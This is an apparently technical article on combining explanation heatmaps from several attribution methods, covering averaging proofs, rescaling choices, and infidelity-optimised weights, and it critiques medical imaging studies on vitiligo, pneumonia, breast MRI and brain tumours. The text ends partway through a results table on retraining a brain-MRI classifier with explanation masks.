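A panel of heatmaps leaves the doctor to decide which one to believe. Averaging removes that decision by combining them into one picture. Software brings the heatmaps of several methods to a common scale, adds them pixel by pixel and divides by the number of methods. Supporters expect the methods' separate mistakes to cancel out, as random errors do when thermometer readings are averaged. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) supports this expectation with a short proof.

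### Why an average beats the typical method

Take one pixel and suppose that it has a true importance $t$. Each of $J$ methods gives it a score $e_j$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these scores. The error of method $j$ then splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

$$e_j - t = (e_j - \bar e) + (\bar e - t).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2(e_j - \bar e)(\bar e - t)$. The cross terms add up to zero over all the methods, because the scores' distances above their own average exactly balance the distances below it. What remains is

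$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - t)^2 = (\bar e - t)^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2.$$

The left side is the methods' mean squared error. The right side is the squared error of the average plus the spread of the methods around it. The equation still holds when summed over all pixels and images. Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the methods' mean squared error, and the two are equal only if all the methods produce the same heatmap.

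Suppose three methods score a pixel with errors of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The errors sum to zero, so the average is exactly right. At another pixel the errors are +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3, so the average is off by 0.4, which is worse than the best method's 0.3.

| Errors of the three methods | Mean squared error | Squared error of the average | Spread | Squared error of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
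| +0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.01 |
| +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 | 0.167 | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

The spread is the only quantity in the table that can be calculated from real heatmaps, because the others require the true importance. It is seven times larger at the first pixel, where the average is perfect, than at the second, where the methods nearly agree and are all wrong. The proof therefore doesn't show that agreement between methods is a reason to trust a heatmap. It shows that averaging helps most where the methods disagree, since the average is about as wrong as each method where they agree.

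The proof also does not show that the average will beat the best method. With two methods, the average beats the better one at a given pixel only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.2 average to −0.05, which is closer to zero than either, but errors of +0.1 and −0.4 average to −0.15, which is worse than the first method alone. Averaging does not remove an error that all the methods share, however many methods are used.

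### The assumption of a true explanation

Rieger and Hansen call the true explanation hypothetical, and their proof uses it only as a fixed point for measuring errors. It is less clear that such a point exists. In the X-ray with two opacities, occlusion correctly gave each opacity 0, the drop in the score when that opacity alone is removed. The Shapley rule correctly gave each 0.5, its fair share of the total. The average, 0.25, is not the correct value for either quantity.

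The proof still works in this case for any value of $t$. If $t$ is the Shapley value, occlusion has an error of −0.5 and the average has an error of −0.25. The average is better than the typical method, but a user who wants Shapley values would do better to use the Shapley method. Averaging makes most sense for methods that estimate the same quantity with different errors, such as several runs of LIME with different random samples.

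### Putting heatmaps on one scale

The proof also assumes that the scores have comparable units, which raw heatmaps don't. Occlusion scores are changes in the classifier's output, SmoothGrad scores are gradients that are often close to zero, and Grad-CAM scores are sums of weighted activations. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, averaged seven methods on ordinary photographs. Without rescaling, the method with the largest numbers dominated the average.

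A common remedy is to rescale each heatmap so that its lowest pixel becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Rieger and Hansen instead divided each heatmap by its total, so that its pixels sum to 1. The two procedures can produce quite different averages, although both seem to treat the methods equally.

If Grad-CAM marks a blob of 40 pixels in a 100-pixel image and another method marks 4 pixels elsewhere, all at full strength, then stretching both heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1 and averaging them gives every marked pixel a score of 0.5. The blob covers ten times the area, so the result looks like a Grad-CAM heatmap with a few specks. If each heatmap is instead scaled to sum to one, a pixel in the blob has a score of 1/40 and each of the 4 pixels has 1/4. The averages are 0.0125 and 0.125, so each of the 4 pixels looks ten times as important as a pixel in the blob. Mahlau and Nolde saw the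 first effect in their own averages, where broad heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's contributed more than the others after stretching.

Stretching is also sensitive to stray pixels. If one stray pixel in an integrated gradients heatmap is ten times as strong as the pixels over a skin lesion, the stray pixel becomes 1 and the lesion pixels become 0.1. That heatmap then adds little to the average over the lesion.

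A third option subtracts the heatmap's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, point out that subtracting anything can change a score's meaning, since a region that weakly supports the diagnosis may end up with a negative value. They applied twelve methods to 500 photographs and compared several ways of rescaling. One of their tests, pixel-flipping, removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the classifier's output. Another was the pointing game, which they scored against outlines of the photographed objects.

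| | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the twelve single methods | 0.051 | 0.72 |
| Average, rescaled with mean and standard deviation | 0.023 | 0.79 |
| Average, rescaled with median and interquartile range | 0.061 | 0.70 |

The average did better than a typical method on both tests with one kind of rescaling and worse on both with another. The second result doesn't contradict the proof, because neither test measures squared error. But whether averaging helps can depend on the rescaling, which the phrase "averaged heatmap" doesn't specify. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compare their averages only with the mean of the single methods, so the table can't show whether the best of the twelve would have beaten them.

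### Lowering the score where methods disagree

Rieger and Hansen tried a second version that makes use of disagreement. At each pixel it divides the average by the methods' standard deviation $\sigma$ plus a constant $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{\bar e}{\sigma + \varepsilon}.$$

A pixel on which the methods disagree has a large $\sigma$, which lowers its score. The constant prevents division by almost zero, and its size determines how strong the penalty is. Rieger and Hansen set it to ten times the average standard deviation, which makes the penalty mild. A pixel with three times the usual disagreement scores only 15% lower than one with the same average and the usual disagreement.

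A stronger penalty is risky because it can reduce accurate scores more than inaccurate ones. In the earlier example, the standard deviation is 0.22 at the pixel where the average is exactly right and 0.08 at the pixel where it is off by 0.4.

In 2019, Rieger and Hansen tested both versions on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They averaged five gradient-based methods: plain pixel gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant that filters out negative signals), SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. To score a heatmap, they divided the photograph into about 300 segments, replaced the segments in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. The plain average beat the best single method on four networks, by 0.5 to 3.3 points on a scale of 100, and tied with it on the fifth. The penalty added at most another 0.5 points.

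These gains are modest, but no single method was best on every network. Grad-CAM was best on three, guided backpropagation on one and SmoothGrad on one. Someone who can't test the methods on a new classifier may reasonably prefer an average that matches, nearly matches or beats the best method on each network. The average was also harder to manipulate. When Rieger and Hansen altered images imperceptibly to push a heatmap towards a chosen target, the heatmap's correlation with the target rose by 0.54 for an average of three methods and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods.

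On simpler images of handwritten digits, the average only matched the best method. On 90 photographs where people had marked regions, the average of just SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM was closer to the human marks than the plain average of all five methods. Weak methods can make the average worse, which is the usual argument for weighting the methods unequally.

Mahlau and Nolde found a similar pattern in two tests on 2,000 photographs. Insertion starts from random noise and adds the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap makes the output rise early. Deletion starts from the photograph and replaces those pixels first, so a good heatmap makes the output fall early. The average beat all seven methods on insertion, but three of them beat it on deletion. Subtracting half a standard deviation from the average, another way to penalise disagreement, raised the insertion score from 0.381 to 0.390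 and left deletion almost unchanged. If agreement between methods were a good sign that a pixel mattered to the classifier, penalising disagreement should have helped much more.

### Vitiligo or the after-effect of inflammation

In *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning for Differentiating Vitiligo and Postinflammatory Hypopigmentation*, Alzu'bi, Al Khateeb and colleagues (2026) averaged heatmaps for two skin conditions that are difficult to tell apart. Vitiligo is an autoimmune disease in which the skin loses its pigment cells. Postinflammatory hypopigmentation is a loss of colour after inflammation or injury. Both leave pale patches but need different treatment.

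The team collected 332 photographs from 291 patients, 176 of vitiligo and 156 of postinflammatory hypopigmentation, and dermatologists verified the labels. The classifier was MobileNetV2, a network small enough to run on a phone. It was pretrained on ImageNet, and the team retrained its last 30 layers on the skin photographs. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. The classifier got 315 of the 332 photographs right, or 94.88%, and its AUROC was 0.9885. It mistook nine cases of postinflammatory hypopigmentation for vitiligo and made the opposite mistake eight times. Each training run stopped when the results on the test group no longer improved, so the accuracy is probably a little too high.

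For every photograph, Alzu'bi and colleagues made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They resized the three to the same resolution, removed the signs from the integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scores, stretched each heatmap to the range from 0 to 1 and averaged them with equal weights:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{3}M_{\text{Grad-CAM}} + \tfrac{1}{3}M_{\text{integrated gradients}} + \tfrac{1}{3}M_{\text{SmoothGrad}}.$$

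They then went through one complete test group of 66 photographs and sorted each into one of four scenarios.

| Scenario | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods highlight the same lesion area | 36 | 54.55% |
| One method fails, but the averaged map still shows the lesion | 25 | 37.88% |
| The methods highlight different, complementary parts of the lesion | 4 | 6.06% |
| All three heatmaps are noisy or partly inconsistent | 1 | 1.52% |

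The first three rows add up to 65 of the 66 photographs (36 + 25 + 4), or 98.48%, which is the study's headline figure for its explanations. Alzu'bi and colleagues describe this as the share of photographs with clinically meaningful explanations, and conclude that combining methods is more stable and reliable than using any single one. Sorting a whole test group is better evidence than the few example panels in the brain tumour study. But the 98.48% measures how often the averaged map looked acceptable, and the conclusion requires a comparison with single methods.

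### How much the averaging contributed

The four counts limit what that comparison could have shown. In the 36 photographs where all three methods agreed, any one would have done as well as the average. The average could have helped in the 25 photographs where one method failed, but Alzu'bi and colleagues don't report which one. If it was the same method every time, each of the other two succeeded in all 25. If the four complementary cases count as successes too, a doctor using only one of those two methods would also have had 65 acceptable heatmaps out of 66.

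Averaging would compare most favourably if the failures were spread evenly, with two methods failing eight times and the third nine times. The best single method would then have succeeded on 57 photographs, or 86%. The average's advantage over the best method is therefore between zero and 12 percentage points, and finding the exact figure would require a count of failures for each method.

The scenarios also don't cover three clear heatmaps that all highlight healthy skin, or one good heatmap that is blurred when averaged with two bad ones. An image of either kind would have had to go into a category that doesn't fit it.

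The reviewer must have judged that a method failed by comparing its heatmap with the visible lesion, which is a judgement about plausibility. If the classifier had responded to the background of a photograph and only integrated gradients had revealed it, the reviewer would have counted that heatmap as a failure and the averaged map, with its bright area over the lesion, as a success. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of inference in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, a study of brain tumour MRI. They changed how a classifier was trained, and the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point fell inside the marked region rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. They argue that such a gain doesn't show that the heatmaps reflect the classifier any better, and that researchers should measure localization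 and faithfulness separately.

Alzu'bi and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacks a formal assessment by dermatologists, and they suggest comparing the averaged maps with lesion outlines drawn by experts. They don't say who sorted the 66 photographs or whether two people would have sorted them the same way. They also ran no faithfulness test, such as recolouring the highlighted skin to match the skin around it and checking whether the diagnosis changes. The choice of colour would matter. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of seven explanation methods on breast MRI, reports that their ranking can depend on how the researcher alters the highlighted regions.

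It would also help to know how the scenarios relate to the classifier's mistakes. The classifier made 17 errors in 332 photographs, so a group of 66 would contain three or four on average. Only one photograph in the group lacked a meaningful explanation, so if the group was typical, the reviewer found the heatmap clinically meaningful for at least two wrong diagnoses. Comparing the scenarios of correct and incorrect diagnoses would have directly tested whether agreement makes a diagnosis more reliable, although three or four errors are too few for a firm answer.

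### Three related methods and no signs

Averaging works best with methods that make different mistakes. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all use gradients of the same network. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are especially similar because both average pixel gradients over altered copies of the image. None of the three tests how the classifier responds when part of the skin is hidden, as LIME and occlusion do.

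Suppose that $J$ methods have errors of the same typical size that average out to zero over many pixels, and that any two of them have a correlation of $r$ between their errors. The expected squared error of the average, as a fraction of a single method's, is

$$\frac{1 + (J-1)\,r}{J}.$$

If three methods have equal error variance and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cuts that variance to 1/3 of a single method's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance only falls to 0.87 of a single method's, so the reduction is 13% instead of 67%. Nobody has measured this correlation for the vitiligo classifier. The 36 cases of agreement would look the same whether the methods independently found the right area or shared a mistake.

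Alzu'bi and colleagues removed the signs to prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling, and to match Grad-CAM, which has no negative scores. This creates a separate problem, because in a choice between two diagnoses, the sign shows which one a patch of skin supports. Suppose one patch raises the output for vitiligo and has a score of 0.6 from all three methods. Another patch lowers the output. Grad-CAM gives it 0, and the other two methods give it -0.9, which becomes 0.9 without the sign. Both patches average 0.6 and have the same colour in the final map, although the second is evidence against vitiligo. Separate maps for positive and negative scores would have avoided this.

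### Photographs from the web

All the vitiligo photographs came from King Abdullah University Hospital in Irbid, Jordan. The photographs of postinflammatory hypopigmentation came from the same hospital and from websites. Web images may differ from hospital images in lighting, framing, sharpness or compression. A classifier could use any such difference as a shortcut, because none of the web photographs in this dataset showed vitiligo.

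Alzu'bi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by resizing all images and rescaling their pixel values in the same way, but this doesn't remove differences in lighting or traces of earlier compression. Keeping each patient's photographs in one group doesn't help either, because web images appear in both the training and test groups. The classifier can therefore learn the shortcut during training and benefit from it during testing.

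The errors place some limits on how much the shortcut could explain. A classifier that recognised only the source would call every hospital photograph vitiligo, including all those of postinflammatory hypopigmentation. This classifier mistook postinflammatory hypopigmentation for vitiligo nine times, so either it used more than the source, or the hospital supplied nine or fewer of those 156 photographs. Alzu'bi and colleagues don't give the number. They say most of the images in the dataset came from one institution, but that could be true even if it supplied only vitiligo photographs, which are 53% of the total.

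A partial shortcut is more likely. If 100 of the 156 photographs came from the web and the classifier got all of them right because of their source, the nine errors would all be among the other 56. Its accuracy on hospital photographs of postinflammatory hypopigmentation would then be 84%, compared with the 94% the study reports for the whole class. Reporting the results for hospital photographs alone would be an easy way to check this.

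The averaged maps can't rule out that the classifier relies on artefacts of how the picture was taken. Alzu'bi and colleagues interpret them as showing that it relies instead on the sharpness of the lesion's border, the evenness of its colour and its contrast with the surrounding skin. But a bright band along the edge of a lesion would look the same whether the classifier had responded to the border itself or to the way image compression blurs sharp edges.

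### An earlier combination for pneumonia and COVID-19

Three years earlier, in *Ensemble Image Explainable AI (XAI) Algorithm for Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia and COVID-19* (2023), Zou, Goh and colleagues combined SHAP with Grad-CAM++. Their classifier estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia or COVID-19. They compared the combined heatmap with those of LIME, SHAP, plain pixel gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and asked three radiologists to judge the results.

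| Measure | Combined heatmap |
|---|---|
| Decision impact | 0.72 |
| Confidence impact | 0.24 |
| Precision against the radiologists' judgement | 0.52 |
| Recall against the radiologists' judgement | 0.57 |
| F1, which balances precision and recall | 0.50 |
| IoU with the radiologists' judgement | 0.36 |
| Mean trust vote | 70.2% |

The first two measures concern faithfulness. *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019) proposed judging an explanation by how much the highlighted parts of an image affect the network's decisions and its confidence in them. A decision impact of 0.72 probably means that removing the highlighted area changed the decision in 72% of cases. However, *Automated bone marrow cell classification using ensemble learning* uses "decision impact ratio" to mean the relative change in confidence, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.33 even if the decision stays the same.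 Zou and colleagues describe their result as comparable to those of the other methods, so combining SHAP and Grad-CAM++ brought no clear gain in faithfulness.

The next four measures compare the heatmap with the region the radiologists considered relevant. A precision of 0.52 means that, on average, about half of the highlighted area lay within that region. A recall of 0.57 means that the heatmap covered a little more than half of the region. Despite this moderate match, the radiologists trusted the combined heatmap more than any other.

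Part of the reason may be how Zou and colleagues built it. According to Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues, the method is not a plain average. It trains a regression model to predict an expert's outline of the lesion from the two heatmaps. The type of model they describe, kernel ridge regression, compares the heatmaps of a new image with those of the training images. In its standard form, its prediction is a weighted sum of the training outlines,

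$$\hat m = \sum_i w_i\, m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the outline for training image $i$ and the weight $w_i$ depends on these comparisons. A pixel that lies outside every training outline always gets a score of 0. If a classifier relied on a hospital marker in the corner of the image, SHAP and Grad-CAM++ could both highlight the marker and the combined heatmap would still leave it blank.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues tested this approach on their photographs, using a version that gives small objects more weight. The pointing game score rose from 0.72 for the typical single method to 0.81. The pixel-flipping score, where lower is better, doubled from 0.051 to 0.102. Training on outlines made the heatmaps more plausible but less faithful, at least on everyday photographs.

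Voters on trust can't detect such a trade-off, because they see the heatmap and not how the classifier reached its decision. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced one of the two methods that Zou and colleagues combined, used a similar vote. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning compared its heatmaps with Grad-CAM's on ordinary photographs. They preferred Grad-CAM++ in 44% of comparisons and Grad-CAM in 22%, and rated the rest as equal. Radiologists are better judges of lungs, but they can't see what the network computed either.

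The 70% figure is the average vote of three radiologists on how much they trusted a heatmap. It doesn't measure how often the classifier correctly predicted a patient's death, but Koyyada and Singh's *Ensemble of explainable artificial intelligence predictions through discriminate regions* later reported it as the accuracy of the method of Zou and colleagues.

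## Weighting methods by how faithful they test

Equal weights give a poor method as much influence as a good one. Mahlau and Nolde tested the effect of this on their photographs by starting with the best of their seven methods and adding the rest in order of quality. Adding the fourth, fifth and seventh methods each lowered the average's insertion score, and on deletion the average of the best two methods scored better than that of any larger group. Their penalty for disagreement doesn't solve this problem, because it treats all methods alike. It also helped little on a second dataset, of traffic signs, raising the insertion score from 0.674 to 0.680.

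Another option is to test the heatmaps and combine them so that the result scores as well as possible. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposed early schemes that make explanations either simpler or less sensitive to small changes in the input. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) directly calculates the best weights for two tests, infidelity, which measures faithfulness, and sensitivity.

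### Infidelity and sensitivity

Infidelity treats a heatmap as a prediction. If a heatmap gives two regions scores of 0.3 and 0.1, it predicts that hiding both will lower the classifier's output by 0.4. If the output actually falls by 0.25, the gap is 0.15 and the squared gap is 0.0225. Infidelity is the average squared gap over many random choices of what to hide:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in H} e_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_H)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

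Here $H$ is the set of hidden regions, $e_i$ is the heatmap's score for region $i$, $f(x)$ is the output for the original image and $f(x_H)$ is the output after hiding $H$. Lower values are better. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general definition that allows any change to the image, not only hiding regions.

Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image barely changes. Yeh and colleagues add a small disturbance $\delta$ of size at most $r$, recalculate the heatmap $\Phi$ and record the largest difference:

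$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \big\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\big\|.$$

Decker and colleagues optimise the average difference over random disturbances instead.

Low sensitivity alone is not enough, because a heatmap that never changes has a perfect score of zero. Guided backpropagation, for example, had the lowest sensitivity of the single methods on three of the four convolutional networks that Decker and colleagues tested. Yet *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites research showing that guided backpropagation works like an edge detector, whatever the network has learned. Weights based only on sensitivity could therefore favour a method that explains very little.

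Some evidence suggests that low infidelity makes heatmaps more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that combined a photograph of a bird or frog with a caption. One classifier relied on the photograph and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from heatmaps which half each classifier used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. With a heatmap designed to minimise infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. However, that heatmap minimised infidelity specifically for the case where the left or right half of the picture is hidden, so it was fitted to the question participants had to answer. Each percentage is also based on only 32 answers.

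### What Decker and colleagues guarantee

Suppose that method $j$ predicts a drop of $p_j(H)$ when the software hides $H$, and that the observed drop is $d(H)$. Decker and colleagues choose the weights $\omega_j$ that minimise the combined heatmap's infidelity:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_j \omega_j\, p_j(H) - d(H)\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \omega_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \omega_j = 1.$$

Because the weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, the combined prediction always lies between the lowest and highest predictions of the single methods. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly. Decker and colleagues solve it separately for every image. They also offer weights that minimise sensitivity, and default weights that minimise the sum of the two measures.

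Their first theorem applies the error decomposition for averages to unequal weights, with infidelity as the error. Unlike the earlier proof, it doesn't assume that each pixel has a true importance, because infidelity compares an explanation's predictions with measurable drops in the model's output.

Optimised weights can't give a higher infidelity than the plain average or the best single method, because both are among the possible weightings. This holds only for the image, classifier and way of hiding regions used in the optimisation. It doesn't extend to other tests of faithfulness, or to whether the diagnosis is right.

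The software also has to estimate the weights from a limited number of trials. A second theorem covers the resulting error. For $k$ methods and $m$ trials, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights' infidelity exceeds the lowest possible by no more than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, not a disturbance to the image. The proof sets $C$ to at least five times the largest squared gap that any single method can produce. Decker and colleagues used 50 trials and combined seven methods in most of their tests. For those tests, the bound at 95% certainty is at least 3.9 times the largest squared gap. Infidelity can't exceed the largest squared gap anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing for 50 trials. About 770 trials would be needed before the bound ruled anything out.

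The support for using 50 trials therefore comes from experiments. Decker and colleagues fitted the weights on 50 trials, each blurring a random area that covered 20% of the image, then measured infidelity on 200 new areas. Across 500 ImageNet photographs and five networks, the optimised weights had 7% to 13% lower infidelity than the best single method. The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks, slightly on some and clearly on others.

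### One region and two fill colours

The best weights depend on how the test hides a region. Suppose that covering an opacity on a chest X-ray with one colour lowers the pneumonia score by 0.4. Method A predicted a drop of 0.6 and method B a drop of 0.2, so their average is exactly right. With another colour, the score falls by only 0.2. The heatmaps haven't changed, but B alone is now exactly right, so A should get no weight.

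| Weights | Predicted drop | Squared error if the drop is 0.4 | Squared error if the drop is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| B alone | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| One quarter A, three quarters B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the best weights for a test that uses both fill colours equally often. These weights are a reasonable compromise but aren't exact for either colour. If a third colour produced a drop of 0.1, no permitted weights could match it, because both methods predicted a larger drop.

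The choice of regions to hide also affects which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several common explanation methods each minimise infidelity for a particular kind of change to the image. Plain gradients are best for tiny changes to one pixel at a time, occlusion for removing one pixel at a time, and Shapley values for hiding random sets of pixels with the frequencies used by Kernel SHAP.

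In the X-ray with two opacities, either one is enough for a pneumonia score of 1. Hiding one opacity leaves the score unchanged, which matches its occlusion value of 0, while its Shapley value of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. Hiding both lowers the score by 1, which matches the sum of the two Shapley values, while the two occlusion values add up to 0, for a squared error of 1. Which method scores better therefore depends on whether the researcher chooses a test that hides one opacity or both.

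Infidelity can conflict with other faithfulness tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare it with sufficiency, which checks whether the highlighted region alone keeps the output high, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing that region lowers the output. They prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A heatmap that marks only the left opacity would pass the sufficiency test perfectly but fail the comprehensiveness test completely.

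Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise mostly because the tests check different claims about the classifier, not because of measurement errors. The choice of test therefore has to depend on what the explanation is for. A doctor might want to know whether the diagnosis would change without the left opacity, or whether that opacity is enough to produce it. These questions call for different tests, which could give the explanation methods different weights.

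Changing the fill may matter less over many images than in the one-region example. When Decker and colleagues fitted weights with blur on ResNet18 and tested them with zeros, the infidelity was 2.82, compared with 3.14 for the best single method and 3.16 for equal weights. With the image's mean colour, the figures were 2.78, 3.10 and 3.23. This is good evidence that the weights aren't specific to blur, at least for everyday photographs.

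However, the gain didn't carry over to a different test of faithfulness, a form of pixel-flipping in which the software fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. Averaged over nine amounts of removal, the output fell by 9.50 with the weights optimised for infidelity, by 9.57 with equal weights and by 9.84 with the best single method. Weights optimised for low sensitivity, and not for faithfulness, did best, with a fall of 10.37.

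### A comparison on medical images

Decker and colleagues also make the comparison missing from the vitiligo study. In an appendix, they compare equal and optimised weights with the best single method on three medical datasets, which contain small images of blood cells, skin lesions and colon tissue. For each dataset, they used six gradient-based methods to explain a ResNet18 network's answers on 500 images.

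| Infidelity (lower is better) | Best single method | Equal weights | Weights for infidelity | Weights for infidelity and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11.60 | 12.71 | 10.66 | 11.80 |
| Skin lesions | 0.321 | 0.332 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Colon tissue | 5.145 | 5.153 | 4.850 | 5.135 |

Equal weights did worse than the best single method on all three datasets. Weights optimised for low infidelity did better than the best single method by 6% to 12%. The default weights, which are also optimised for low sensitivity, had almost none of that advantage and did better than the best single method only on colon tissue. But their heatmaps were less sensitive than those from equal weights on all three datasets.

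The comparison lacks a control that picks the best single method for each image. The optimised weights can change with every image, but the best single method in the table is the one with the lowest average over all 500. If integrated gradients were best for half the images and SmoothGrad for the other half, picking the better one for each image would beat both methods' averages without combining anything. On ImageNet, the weight of a given method often ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 between images, so this kind of selection could account for much of the improvement. Decker and colleagues could check this by using the same 50 trials to pick one method per image.

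The medical tests also use the same kind of score to fit the weights and to judge them, so they show that the optimisation works as intended, but not that a doctor would learn more from the result. The pixel-flipping test, which the infidelity weights failed on photographs, would be worth repeating on these images.

### Four ways to hide part of a breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* suggests how much the faithfulness test can matter for a harder medical task. The study used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The classifier was a transformer, which divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others, called attention. Its accuracy was only 57%, although its AUROC for malignant cases was 0.81.

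The researchers applied seven explanation methods and removed patches in order of importance, 5% at a time. They replaced the removed patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the darkest value in the scan. A fourth approach, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and excluded the patches from the network's calculations. The scores below are the area under the classifier's confidence curve, so lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

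| Method | Deletion, dark | Deletion, darkest in scan | Deletion, bright | Deletion, attention masking | Insertion, attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

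Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients, was narrowly best with the dark fill. Grad-CAM was best with the other two fill colours, and the two methods tied with attention masking. These two methods led every time and their confidence intervals overlap, although the study presents the differences as a strong effect on the ranking. Lower in the ranking, HiResCAM was slightly worse than Grad-SAM on all four deletion tests but clearly better on insertion.

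The dark fill is a more serious problem for calculating weights. It made every method look about as good as removing patches at random, probably because the altered scans were so unlike real ones that the classifier's confidence collapsed whichever patches were removed. Attention masking, by contrast, separated the leading methods from random order by 0.176. Weights fitted to the dark-fill test would mostly reflect noise, even though the optimisation would still produce them.

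In some cases, the researchers averaged a single method's heatmaps across the three possible diagnoses, so that they could compare that method with ones that produce the same heatmap whatever the diagnosis. For Grad-CAM, the deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475 with averaging, close to the score for random order. Part of the change may come from the absolute gradients also used in the averaged version. The result is not evidence about averaging Grad-CAM with LIME or SHAP, and the study didn't test weighted combinations of methods.

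### New networks need new weights

Even with an agreed test, a hospital would have to recalculate the weights for each network. Decker and colleagues found that the methods with the largest weights differed from network to network. Similarly, Elangovan and Ting argue that a claim about the stability of explanations applies only to a particular combination of network and method.

They measure stability by how little the heatmap for the same image changes as the network continues to train, which is different from low sensitivity. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They then took 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, and compared each image's heatmaps from the two stages. The figures are the average IoU of the highlighted areas.

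| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears the most stable network with LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, while DenseNet201 appears the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, though Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal. Both methods are gradient-based, so the experiment can't show how LIME or SHAP would behave.

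Elangovan and Ting's results suggest that a software update could make old weights unsuitable, since the heatmaps changed after fine-tuning even where the diagnosis stayed correct. Elangovan and Ting didn't calculate any weights themselves. Decker and colleagues report that recalculating weights on a workstation takes about one second per image for infidelity and 8 to 37 seconds for sensitivity. These times are manageable, but weights that change with each image make heatmaps harder to compare. Two patients' heatmaps could differ because the classifier used different evidence or because the software mixed the methods differently.

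Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 because its stability barely depends on the explanation method. They describe the three networks as equally good at the diagnosis because all have an AUROC above 0.99, but DenseNet201's accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 97.3% for each of the other two. On the 3,354 test images, choosing DenseNet201 for its more consistent heatmaps would mean about 215 wrong diagnoses instead of 91.

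## Using several explanations to retrain the classifier

Akgündoğdu and Çelikbaş (2025), in *Explainable deep learning framework for brain tumor detection*, used explanations to change the classifier itself, whereas panels, averages and weights change only what the reader sees. They trained a convolutional network on brain MRI scans and explained its answers with LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP. They then turned the explanations into masks marking the pixels that mattered, and used the masks to enhance the data for a second round of training.

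| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| BRATS2019, accuracy | 97.20% | 99.40% |
| BRATS2019, tumours found | 98.00% | 99.20% |
| BRATS2019, healthy scans recognised | 96.40% | 99.60% |
| BRATS2019, AUROC | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| BR35H, accuracy | 96.80% | 99.80% |

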